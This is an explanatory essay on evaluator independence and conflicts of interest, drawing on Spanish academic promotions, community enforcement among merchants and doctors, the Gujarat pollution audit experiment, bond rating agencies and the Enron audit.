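A rough calculation suggests that a small discipline can run out of evaluators without strong ties to the candidates. In the smaller disciplines, the chance that any one seat would go to someone with a strong tie to a particular candidate (an adviser, co-author or colleague) was about 8%. An exam for full professorships had about 27 candidates on average. If ties were spread at random, only about one professor in ten would have no strong tie to any of them. Spain had roughly 40 eligible full professors per discipline, so about four would be left to fill seven seats.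 In practice, a few more would be free because ties cluster, as several candidates may come from the same department. But a small discipline would also start with fewer than 40 professors.

A committee could instead ask evaluators to step out only when it discusses their own friends. That works reasonably well in Italy, where any number of candidates can qualify, but badly when there are only three posts, as in a typical Spanish exam for full professorships, because an evaluator can still help a friend by marking down the friend's rivals.

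Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest defining disciplines broadly enough that there are enough evaluators without strong ties to the candidates. But the added evaluators will know less about the candidates' work, and a committee can lose more in knowledge than it gains in independence. Foreign specialists can also serve, at least in subjects that don't depend on national law or language. In a specialism with only a dozen members, hiding names won't help much, because members can recognise each other's work. An organisation may then have to accept an evaluator who knows the candidate well, and ask someone from a neighbouring field to check any favourable verdict.

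## When close-knit professions police themselves

In a small specialism, evaluators with no ties to the candidates are hard to find. But the same ties could make formal evaluation less necessary. News of bad work travels fast when everyone knows everyone, and a specialist who loses their colleagues' trust has few other people to work with. Economists use the term "community enforcement" for this kind of self-policing, in which members of a profession or industry detect and punish poor work themselves.

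### How a community deters cheating

Community enforcement has three steps. Someone sees the poor work, the news spreads to other members, and the members who hear it withhold future business, for instance by no longer referring patients to the offender. A member thinking of cheating can compare the gain with the expected loss:

expected loss = chance that someone sees the offence × share of members who hear about it × value of future business

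Suppose that a member gains 20 by cheating, that their future business with the whole group is worth 100, and that each offence has a 50% chance of being seen. If the news reaches 80% of members, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40, which is more than the gain. If it reaches only 20%, the expected loss is 10, and cheating is profitable. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the news reaches 40% of members. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that every member brings in the same amount of business and that everyone who hears the news stops doing business with the cheat.

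How far news travels depends partly on the network's density, the share of all possible pairs of members who know each other. In a profession of 100 people with a density of 0.8, a witness who tells every acquaintance reaches about 80% of the profession at once. With a density of 0.2, the witness reaches about 20%. If one in ten of those people repeats the story to everyone they know, and acquaintances are scattered at random, about 47% of the profession will have heard it after the second telling. The expected loss is then about 23, which is just enough to deter.

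In practice, acquaintances aren't scattered at random. If the 100 people belong to five cliques of 20 with no contact between them, a story that starts in one clique reaches only a fifth of the profession. A few people who belong to two cliques may matter more to how far a story spreads than the overall density of acquaintance.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed mathematically that self-interested people can keep each other honest even if they keep changing partners. In one of its two main results, members of a community know only their own experience. Each member deals honestly until someone cheats them, and from then on cheats everybody. Cheating spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the person who started it. This prospect can deter the first offence, but the punishment falls mostly on innocent people, and a single misunderstanding could set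 it off.

In the other result, each member carries a label that records whether they have behaved properly. Other members punish anyone with a bad label, and those who don't can get a bad label themselves. If everyone can see the labels, a community can sustain any arrangement that benefits all its members, as long as they care enough about the future.

In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe exclusion as a powerful threat in small groups, where members can observe each other accurately, and retaliation that spreads from member to member as a way to support cooperation in large groups. Professions have to rely on exclusion, because surgeons can't reasonably retaliate for a colleague's bad operation by operating badly themselves.

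### Merchants who cheat other merchants

The best-known historical example of community enforcement is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who sold them and could easily lie about the price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied this problem using the geniza documents, letters and other papers from the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. He concluded that the merchants formed a coalition whose members employed one another as agents, passed on news in their business letters, and refused as a group to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

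A later paper by Greif, *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, adds a game-theoretical model and stresses how the coalition passed on information. In one of his examples, from about 1055, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with the agent.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, call Greif's account "untenable". In an earlier version (2008), they argued that the Maghribis used the courts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. On their reading, a cheated merchant relied on the law and on a small circle of people who knew both sides.

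Greif, in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that he had always said the traders used courts for various purposes, and he rejects each of the other criticisms. By his count, the documents reflect thousands of relationships between merchants and agents but include fewer than six court papers that might concern a dispute between a merchant and an agent. About three-quarters of the relationships had no legal contract.

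Greif's figures are good evidence that merchants seldom sued their agents, but weaker evidence that the whole group boycotted cheats. A merchant who didn't sue may have complained only to a few friends, and the threat of a lawsuit may have settled some disputes. In the example's terms, Greif thinks the news reached something like 80% of members and that they acted on it, while Edwards and Ogilvie's narrow circle is closer to 20%. The surviving letters may not be enough to show who is right.

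In *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, Bernstein offers a possible middle way by treating the traders as a "bridge and cluster" network, in which a few people connect tight local groups. News could then travel far without every merchant knowing all the others.

Lisa Bernstein had better evidence for her earlier study of diamond dealers, *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), because she could interview the dealers and read their rules. Dealers in New York often sold valuable stones on credit with little more than a handshake. Members of the city's Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who were also dealers, instead of going to court. The arbitrators kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. Otherwise, diamond exchanges around the world displayed the loser's photograph in their clubrooms.

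The photograph works much like Kandori's label, because a dealer in Antwerp who has never met the offender can see it and refuse to trade. Keeping the case secret until then makes it easier to complain, because a dealer can pursue a claim against a colleague without ruining them. The dealers still relied partly on the state, since courts would enforce the arbitrators' awards.

When a Maghribi agent or diamond dealer cheated someone, the victim was also a member of the trade. Victims had money to recover, knew whom to tell, and could describe the offence in terms that other members understood. Those members had a selfish reason to listen, because the same person might cheat them next.

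### The cost of speaking up

Witnesses who haven't lost anything have less reason to report an offence, and reporting can lose them business. Suppose that each of the 100 members brings a witness 1 unit of future business, and that reporting is worth 5 units to the witness, perhaps because it clears their conscience. Suppose also that one in ten of the offender's acquaintances will stop dealing with anyone who reports the offender. In the profession with a density of 0.8, the offender has about 80 acquaintances, so the witness would lose about 8 units by reporting and keeps quiet. With a density of 0.2, the offender has about 20 acquaintances, so the witness would lose only about 2 units and reports the offence.

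A close-knit network spreads news better but may also give witnesses more reason to suppress it. This incentive to suppress news matters less when the victim is a member, because someone who lost 20 to a cheat and has a good chance of getting it back by complaining will complain whether the network is close-knit or loose.

The expected loss from cheating should therefore include the chance that a witness reports it. In the dense network, where news reaches 80% of members, at least half of the witnesses have to report cheating to deter someone who would gain 20 from it. If only a quarter do, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 100, or 10, the same as when every witness reported it but the news reached only 20% of members.

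When the victim is a patient or client, all three steps are weaker. Patients may not know that anything went wrong, since medical treatment is often a credence good. Those who do know have no easy way to tell the surgeon's colleagues. Colleagues who find out are in no danger, unlike a merchant who hears about a dishonest agent. They may even lose money by acting, as the pathologists did when Paterson stopped sending them work. In theory, a profession could solve this with Kandori's labels, by punishing members who go on dealing with an offender, but it would first have to treat harm to outsiders as an offence worth a bad label.

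Retaliation can take the form of bullying as well as lost business. When Ockenden reviewed another English maternity service, at the Shrewsbury and Telford trust, 65% of the staff surveyed said they had seen or suffered bullying at work. ITV News's *'They will make your life hell'* (2022) took its headline from one worker's answer. Staff with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond, so the true share could be lower, but a midwife wondering whether to report a colleague would still have had good reason to take the risk seriously.

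### Doctors who know about a colleague

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson found that community enforcement broke down in a medical group of about 50 doctors, whom he interviewed and observed for *Doctoring Together* (1975). The doctors knew little about each other's work beyond what they noticed when they shared a patient, and they regarded many mistakes as ones anyone could make. A doctor who thought a colleague had done something worse might speak to him privately. If that failed, the doctor stopped referring patients to him, but usually didn't try to get others to do the same.

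Each doctor in Freidson's group could protect his own patients while the colleague went on treating everyone else's. If only one member in 50 withdraws their business, the expected loss in the example falls to about 1, against a gain of 20. Freidson studied a single practice half a century ago and did not set out to measure how often doctors harmed patients. But he shows that members can sincerely punish an offender and still have almost no effect, because each does it privately.

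A much larger survey gives a more favourable picture. In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (2010), DesRoches and colleagues surveyed American doctors in seven specialties, and 1,891 replied, or 64% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 64% fully agreed that doctors should report all significantly impaired or incompetent colleagues. About 17% had direct personal knowledge of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and 67% of these said they had reported the colleague to the relevant authority.

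If two-thirds of those who knew about cheating reported it, that would be enough to deter it in the example's dense profession, because the expected loss would be about 27 against a gain of 20. The true reporting rate is probably lower than 67%, because doctors who kept quiet had less reason to return the questionnaire or answer it candidly. The question also covered only colleagues whom the respondent already considered incompetent, and Freidson's doctors were slow to reach that opinion of anyone. Incompetent doctors also may not know that they are incompetent, so the threat of a report can't deter them as it would a cheat.

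The most common reason for not reporting was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%), followed by the belief that nothing would come of a report (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). The first belief also kept some of Paterson's colleagues quiet, and it could be a particular problem in a close-knit profession, where everyone knows that everyone else knows. Fear of retribution came only third, which suggests that the example above may exaggerate its importance. But respondents may have underreported fear, because it is more respectable to say that they thought someone else was dealing with the problem than to admit to being afraid.

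Enforcement by colleagues also works better on some people than on others. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, quotes a paper in which Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues explain why British medicine lost the right to regulate itself. They thought the old collegial system was enough to keep most doctors good but could not control the few who were unwilling, incapable or indifferent. A doctor who values colleagues' respect will usually respond to a quiet word, but one who doesn't can carry on for years, especially if patients keep coming without colleagues' referrals.

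Richard Cruess, a Canadian professor of surgery, told CMAJ that the profession used to punish gross negligence but overlooked many smaller lapses. Small lapses are easier to excuse, and witnesses have little reason to face the consequences of reporting them. But small lapses are also more frequent, and evaluators who want to prevent rare disasters need to hear about them.

### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

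Colleagues in close contact can also learn bad habits from each other. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, tested this with American financial advisers, whose employment histories and misconduct records are public. Advisers with similar standards may choose to work together, so finding several offenders in one office doesn't show that they influenced each other. Dimmock and colleagues therefore looked at mergers between firms, which gave advisers new co-workers they had not chosen.

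A merger affects a firm in many ways, such as changing its management or bonuses. To separate these effects from the influence of new co-workers, Dimmock and colleagues compared different branches of the same firm after the same merger. In some branches, the newcomers had a history of misconduct, and in others they didn't. Advisers who gained a co-worker with such a history became 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves. The researchers estimate that every 100 cases of misconduct lead to another 59 through the influence of colleagues.

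The effect was stronger between advisers who were demographically similar, such as those of the same ethnicity. People probably talk more to colleagues who resemble them, so this fits the idea that misconduct spreads through personal contact. The study can't show what the advisers learned from each other. They may have learned a particular trick, or may only have noticed that a colleague had cheated clients and kept his job.

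Diamond dealers had reason to stay away from a known offender, but financial advisers had little to fear from one because the victims here were clients. Advisers could even learn from him how to make money. However, the records include only detected misconduct, and a newcomer with a bad history might have drawn closer scrutiny to the whole branch. If so, some of the 37% reflects better detection.

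### Two reviews of English maternity care

Some people conclude from such evidence that nobody should lead a review of their own profession. Two reports on English maternity care, published within a week of each other in June 2026, seem to offer a test of that view. Donna Ockenden, a former senior midwife, led the review of Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust. Valerie Amos, a diplomat who trained as a sociologist, led a national investigation.

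Parston, in *Self-examination rarely works*, finds the differences between the two reports telling, though he doesn't question the integrity of either. As he reads them, the Nottingham review mainly criticised staffing and bullying by managers, and the people it blamed appear to have been non-clinical. The national investigation focused more on clinicians who discriminated against patients or didn't listen to them. He wonders whether sharing a profession with the people under review makes it harder for a chair to speak out.

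The two chairs had different jobs, though. NHS England's *Terms of reference* (2023) required Ockenden to examine cases of death and severe harm at one trust, grade the clinical care in each, and review the trust's leadership, investigations and response to whistleblowers. Amos's terms of reference, *National maternity and neonatal investigation* (2025), called for a single set of national recommendations and listed racism, inequality, buildings and investment among the subjects to cover. HSJ, a health service management magazine, reported that Amos would not formally evaluate the 12 trusts in her investigation, and that families criticised this approach as too "light touch".

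The figures in the table come from the Ockenden review's *Final Report of the Independent Review* (2026) and the National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation's *Independent Investigation into Maternity and Neonatal Services in England* (2026).

| | Nottingham review | National investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Former midwife | No clinical background |
| Specialist help | More than 160 reviewers | Eight expert advisers |
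| Scope | One trust, mostly 2012 to 2025 | All of England, with visits to 12 trusts |
| Families | Over 2,500 cases and over 500 meetings | Over 450 families in person and 10,500 written responses |
| Staff | More than 830 | Over 9,000 |
| Grading of clinical care | Case by case | None |

Parston's summary of the Nottingham findings is hard to reconcile with the clinical failures in the report. Coates-Walker and Mills (2026), in *The Nottingham Ockenden report (2026)*, list failures that recurred at every stage of care. Staff dismissed women's worries on the telephone, misread fetal heart traces and failed to call senior doctors. They gave oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions, when it was unsafe, which led to several brain injuries and stillbirths. Kingsley Napley, a law firm that represents injured families, notes that midwives described some of the behaviour towards women as "cruel".

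Ockenden's reviewers graded each case from 0, for appropriate care, to 3, for major concerns. Grade 2 means that different care might have changed the outcome, and grade 3 that it probably would have. The reviewers gave 21% of the maternity cases a 2 or 3. NHS Employers puts the number of potentially avoidable deaths at 162 (156 babies and six mothers). Families entered the review because something had gone badly wrong, so 21% is not the rate of poor care across all births in Nottingham. But a chair who wanted to protect midwives and doctors would be unlikely to publish these figures.

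The Nottingham review gave a lot of space to working conditions. According to Clyde & Co's *The Ockenden Report* (2026), staff who contributed to it commented most on the effects of short staffing. As a former midwife, Ockenden might be readier to accept short staffing as an explanation, but her terms of reference required her to hear from staff. Amos, who was not a midwife, also reported persistent shortages and staff who feared blame when things went wrong.

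Most of the other differences also follow from what the chairs were asked to do. Amos made recommendations on racism and on buildings because both were in her terms of reference. Her recommendations go mainly to government departments, regulators and trust boards, as one would expect of a national investigation. Parston treats the failure to listen to women as a finding of the lay chair, but it is also a dominant theme of the Nottingham report.

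The lay chair seems to have been less critical on one subject than her remit allowed. Her terms of reference included how far maternity services held a "normal birth" ideology, the belief that birth should involve as little medical intervention as possible even when intervention would be safer. One might expect an outsider to question a profession's beliefs closely, but her eight recommendations don't mention this ideology. JMW, a law firm that acts for claimants and so has its own interests, raises the subject in *Independent National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation*, which argues that her report does not go far enough.

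The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that the midwife was softer on clinicians. It can't rule the idea out either, because Nottingham was not among Amos's 12 trusts and the two chairs never judged the same unit. It also wasn't a clean contrast between a specialist and a lay evaluator, because Amos's advisers included midwives, obstetricians and neonatologists, who took part in all aspects of her work. Ockenden was an external peer, since she shared a profession with the Nottingham midwives but did not work for their trust. She had much of an insider's knowledge but did not have to work alongside the staff she judged.

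People who worked at Nottingham had been giving warnings for a long time. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Ockenden Review delivers final report into maternity care in Nottingham* (2026), the trust's leaders had known about many of the problems since at least 2010. The RCM, the midwives' professional body and trade union, blames a system that refused to listen to women, families and midwives. It has an obvious interest in that interpretation, but other evidence supports it. The Florence Nightingale Foundation counts six external reviews that the trust commissioned between 2015 and 2022. All six were critical, and none led to lasting change.

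Community enforcement thus broke down at its last step in Nottingham. Many people saw the poor care, and enough of them talked that the trust's leaders heard about it. But midwives can't withhold business from their own hospital without resigning. Pregnant women could in principle have gone elsewhere, but most had no way of knowing what the staff knew, and a woman in labour can't easily travel to another city.

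Harriet Hawkins died at birth in 2016. Her parents, Jack and Sarah, worked for the hospital's trust as a doctor and a physiotherapist, and they challenged its internal review of her death. The Week's *‘Abysmally inadequate’ maternity care laid bare in Nottingham* reports that an external review in 2018 found 13 missed opportunities to save her. The parents had an unusual advantage because they were victims who also belonged to the institution, a little like a diamond dealer cheated by another dealer, but it still took them about two years to get an outside verdict.

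The government's response to the Nottingham report tries to deter staff from staying silent and to give outsiders a way to act even if staff say nothing. NCT (2026), a charity for new parents, welcomed stronger powers to compel health service staff to give evidence to future maternity reviews. According to the New Statesman (2026), people who refuse or deliberately withhold information could face up to two years in prison. The government is also extending Martha's Rule, the right to an urgent independent review of a patient's care, to all maternity and neonatal services.

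Martha's Rule looks like the more useful of these measures, because a worried family can invoke it while there is still time to help the patient, without waiting for staff to criticise a colleague. The threat of prison applies only once a review has begun. Before that, a midwife who sees a colleague make a dangerous mistake still has to weigh the good a report might do against the difficulty of working beside that colleague afterwards. Amos recommended that trust boards treat reports of bad behaviour as safety information, which might ease that difficulty if boards act on the reports. Her eight recommendations add to the more than 700 that Sands (2026), a charity for bereaved parents, counted in earlier reports. A national taskforce is due in December 2026 to publish its plan for acting on them.

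## Who chooses and pays the external evaluator

An external evaluator can leave when the review ends, unlike a midwife who reports a colleague and still has to work beside them. But many external evaluators live on their fees, which often come from the organisation they evaluate. That organisation chooses and pays the evaluator, and can hire someone else next year. The investors, regulators and patients who rely on the report usually can't do any of these things.

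An evaluator invited by the client can still be critical. The Heart of England trust asked Martin Lee to watch Paterson operate, and Lee reported faults. But Lee was a surgeon who probably didn't need the trust to invite him again, while a firm that only does audits needs the next contract.

An external evaluator has no friends in the organisation, but can still have a stronger reason to mislead than an internal one when the report goes to outsiders, because the client may prefer a favourable report to a true one. An internal evaluator depends on a single employer, but the manager who pays for an internal report often also reads it, and has little use for flattery if the aim is to find out what is going wrong.

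A client can bias the result just by choosing among evaluations, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that several evaluators judge the same work without bias, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the client publishes only the highest score. On average, that score is 5.6 points too high with two evaluators, 8.5 with three, and 11.6 with five. Publishing the average of the scores would avoid this bias and reduce the random error.

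### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A paid auditor's report can rarely be compared with the truth. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) made this comparison for factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

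Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could lose their certificates for false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

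Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
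- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random 20% of the audited sites, unannounced, and repeated the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The audits and re-checks differed most on airborne particles. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the re-checks found 59%.

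The table covers all the pollutants. The figures come from the researchers' statistical estimates and are rounded.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Excess of "compliant" reports | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so better auditors joining the new scheme doesn't explain the result.

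About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers think those readings were genuine, since the plants had a record of violations.

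The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it. Honest audits reduced pollution where someone with power was likely to act on them, a condition the reviews in Nottingham had lacked.

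### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got the same package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that some parts would do little alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. Re-checks would have less effect if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

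The bonuses are a partial exception because they started a year later. When they began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for existing trends. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for re-checks is weaker. At plants under the old rules, an auditor reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked another of the same auditor's clients.

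The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the people doing the re-checks.

### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Their readers originally paid them. John Moody sold his first ratings in a printed volume in 1909, when no regulation required anyone to use them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that the ratings still moved bond yields, so investors must have thought they contained information.

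Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

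S&P's average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which looks much more like a favour to customers than a general change of method.

But Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with the bonds' actual credit quality, so S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports that reading. After the agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and earlier than agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that a company shares more private information with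 an agency it has hired.

The two findings are compatible. Payment by the issuer may add bias while giving the agency information that reduces its other errors, much as personal ties did on the Spanish promotion committees. Investors could correct a uniform bias by marking every rating down a little, but a bias that depends on how much business each issuer brings would be harder to correct, because investors usually can't see how much that is.

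Later evidence points to a real conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds sold to investors. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so its general competence is unlikely to explain the difference.

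Issuers can also ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the one that offers the highest rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that this practice leads agencies to inflate ratings to win business, but denies that ending issuer payment would be enough to make ratings accurate. His warning is fair, because an agency with no reason to inflate ratings may also have no reason to work hard. In Gujarat, the re-checks and bonuses gave auditors a reason to work hard.

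Evaluators can also be biased when the people who use their ratings pay for them. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which participants who rated companies on behalf of investors leaned towards ratings that suited the client's position. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated and so more likely to notice it.

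### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A client that also buys other services from its evaluator can pressure the evaluator without threatening to replace it. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, both audited and advised the American energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and many of its employees lost their jobs and pensions.

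Consulting makes each client more valuable to the audit firm, and a client can probably cancel a consulting project without raising the suspicion among investors that dismissing its auditor may cause. The firm's consultants may also advise on arrangements that their colleagues then have to audit.

Enron's collapse can't show how much the consulting fees mattered, because Andersen would have wanted to keep the audit fees too. People also remember the case because it ended badly. A proper test would compare many audits by firms that sold their clients a lot of consulting with audits by firms that sold little or none. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial audits has found that such incentives favour management, but they are arguing for a new way to fund AI evaluations and don't go into the evidence.

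The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 severely restricted the other services that American auditors could sell to their audit clients, and created a body to oversee audit firms. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that the restrictions on auditors seem to be working so far, but that selling other services is still a conflict of interest at rating agencies. In 2015, Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and another $1.2 billion from its analytics business.

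### When reputation is enough

A common reply is that an evaluator who lies will lose the trust that makes their reports worth buying. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument for rating agencies, saying they depend so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth the risk. But it also cites studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, in which the source of payment affected ratings.

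Whether the argument works depends on the numbers. Suppose that an auditor has 20 equally valuable clients and one of them deserves a bad report. An honest report loses that client. A false one keeps all 20 unless someone exposes it, in which case the auditor loses them all. Honesty pays if:

chance of exposure × value of all clients > value of the client at risk

The chance of exposure has to be above 5% with 20 clients and above 50% with two. Large clients weaken the auditor's incentive in the same way. If the client at risk is one of the 20 and also buys consulting worth nine times its audit fee, it provides 10 of the auditor's 29 units of income, and the chance of exposure has to be above 34%.

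Delay also weakens the deterrent. If exposure takes ten years and the auditor discounts future income by 10% a year, the threatened loss is worth 39% as much today. The chance of exposure needed to deter the auditor with 20 equal clients then rises from 5% to 13%. A partner who plans to retire in five years may not be deterred at all.

The calculation also assumes that exposure drives clients away, but whether it does depends on the readers. People who bought Moody's book in 1909 could stop buying it if the ratings were poor. In Gujarat, the plants chose their auditors, and a reputation for leniency could win business. The regulator had to accept reports from any certified auditor unless it took the trouble to revoke the auditor's certificate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old rules, but the higher fees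 clearly weren't enough to keep most reports honest.

Reputation therefore works best as a check on an evaluator that has many clients of similar size, whose mistakes come to light quickly, and whose readers can turn to other evaluators. A laboratory that tests a common product for hundreds of manufacturers may well meet these conditions, but an auditor who assesses the risk of rare disasters for three large clients does not meet the first two.

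Andersen had many clients and a famous name, and it still failed at Enron. The firm collapsed soon afterwards, but damage to its reputation may not have been the only cause, because a jury also convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. Little of the firm was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Particular partners also made the decisions on the Enron audit, and they could gain from keeping the client while the whole firm bore the risk.

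### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies weaken different parts of the client's influence over the evaluator. Some also mean losing knowledge, because an evaluator who has worked with a client for years knows where to look for problems.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost in knowledge of the client |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the Gujarat package, with no separate estimate | The evaluator may be new to the client each time |
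| Fixed fees from a pool | Part of the Gujarat package, with no separate estimate | None directly, but clients may share less private information |
| Mandatory rotation | No separate estimate, and false reports were common in Gujarat despite a three-year limit | Each new evaluator has to start again |
| Re-checks | Tentative evidence of more accurate reports | None, since the first evaluator can stay |
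| Bonuses for accuracy | Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations | None, but they require re-checks |

Mandatory rotation limits how much future income an auditor can lose by offending a client. An auditor in the last permitted year has no renewal to protect, and may worry about what the successor will find. But the client still chooses the successor, and a lenient auditor can hope for work from other companies. If auditors obeyed Gujarat's three-year limit, this may be why it did so little. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supported mandatory rotation in 2002, but legislators left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

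The amount of knowledge lost when auditors are rotated or reassigned depends on the work. If an auditor needs 20 days of a 100-day audit to learn a client's books, appointing a new auditor every year means spending a fifth of the time on learning. With five-year terms, that share falls to 4%. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for this reason. Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant and followed a standard procedure, so a new auditor could do the job nearly as well.

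If clients pool their fees, no single client can reward a favourable report. But the pool needs an independent manager, or the clients may together influence the choice of evaluator. Pooling could also weaken the close relationship that seems to have given issuer-paid rating agencies better information, unless clients have a legal duty to open their records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses such schemes for AI companies and notes that there is still little evidence on how well the alternatives to payment by the client work.

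Where re-checks are possible, they are the most attractive option, because they keep an experienced evaluator in place and make a bad evaluation more likely to be exposed. But they only work if someone can repeat the measurement at reasonable cost. A second team can take another sample of waste water within days, whereas checking an opinion on a complicated company's accounts would require it to learn much of what the first team knew.

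Gujarat kept most of the package after the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes new guidelines that require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator adopted a predetermined fee. J-PAL is the research network behind the study and 3ie supported it, so both have an interest in presenting it as a success.

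India's national government has gone less far. Its Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors but leave their fees to later guidelines. Another clause allows auditors to do audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the owner of the plant or mine. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government was presenting these audits as a way to stop illegal mining. Guidelines that let mine owners choose their auditors or negotiate the fee would restore much of the arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat.

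## Self-regulation with an outside authority behind it

The regulator in Gujarat could close a factory but needed someone else to measure its discharge. By contrast, members of an industry that polices itself can recognise poor work but rarely punish it when the victims are outsiders. Several American industries have tried, in very different ways, to combine specialists' knowledge with a public authority's power.

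| | Who inspects | Who sees the result | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Institute staff and employees of other plants | The plant's managers and the industry's chief executives | Pressure from other chief executives, then a report to the regulator |
| Chemicals, before 2005 | Each company inspects itself | The trade association | Expulsion, in theory |
| Company audits, before 2002 | Another audit firm | Anyone | Loss of clients |
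| Company audits, after 2002 | Full-time inspectors for a government-backed board | The audit firm and the regulators, and the public in part | Fines or a ban on auditing listed companies |
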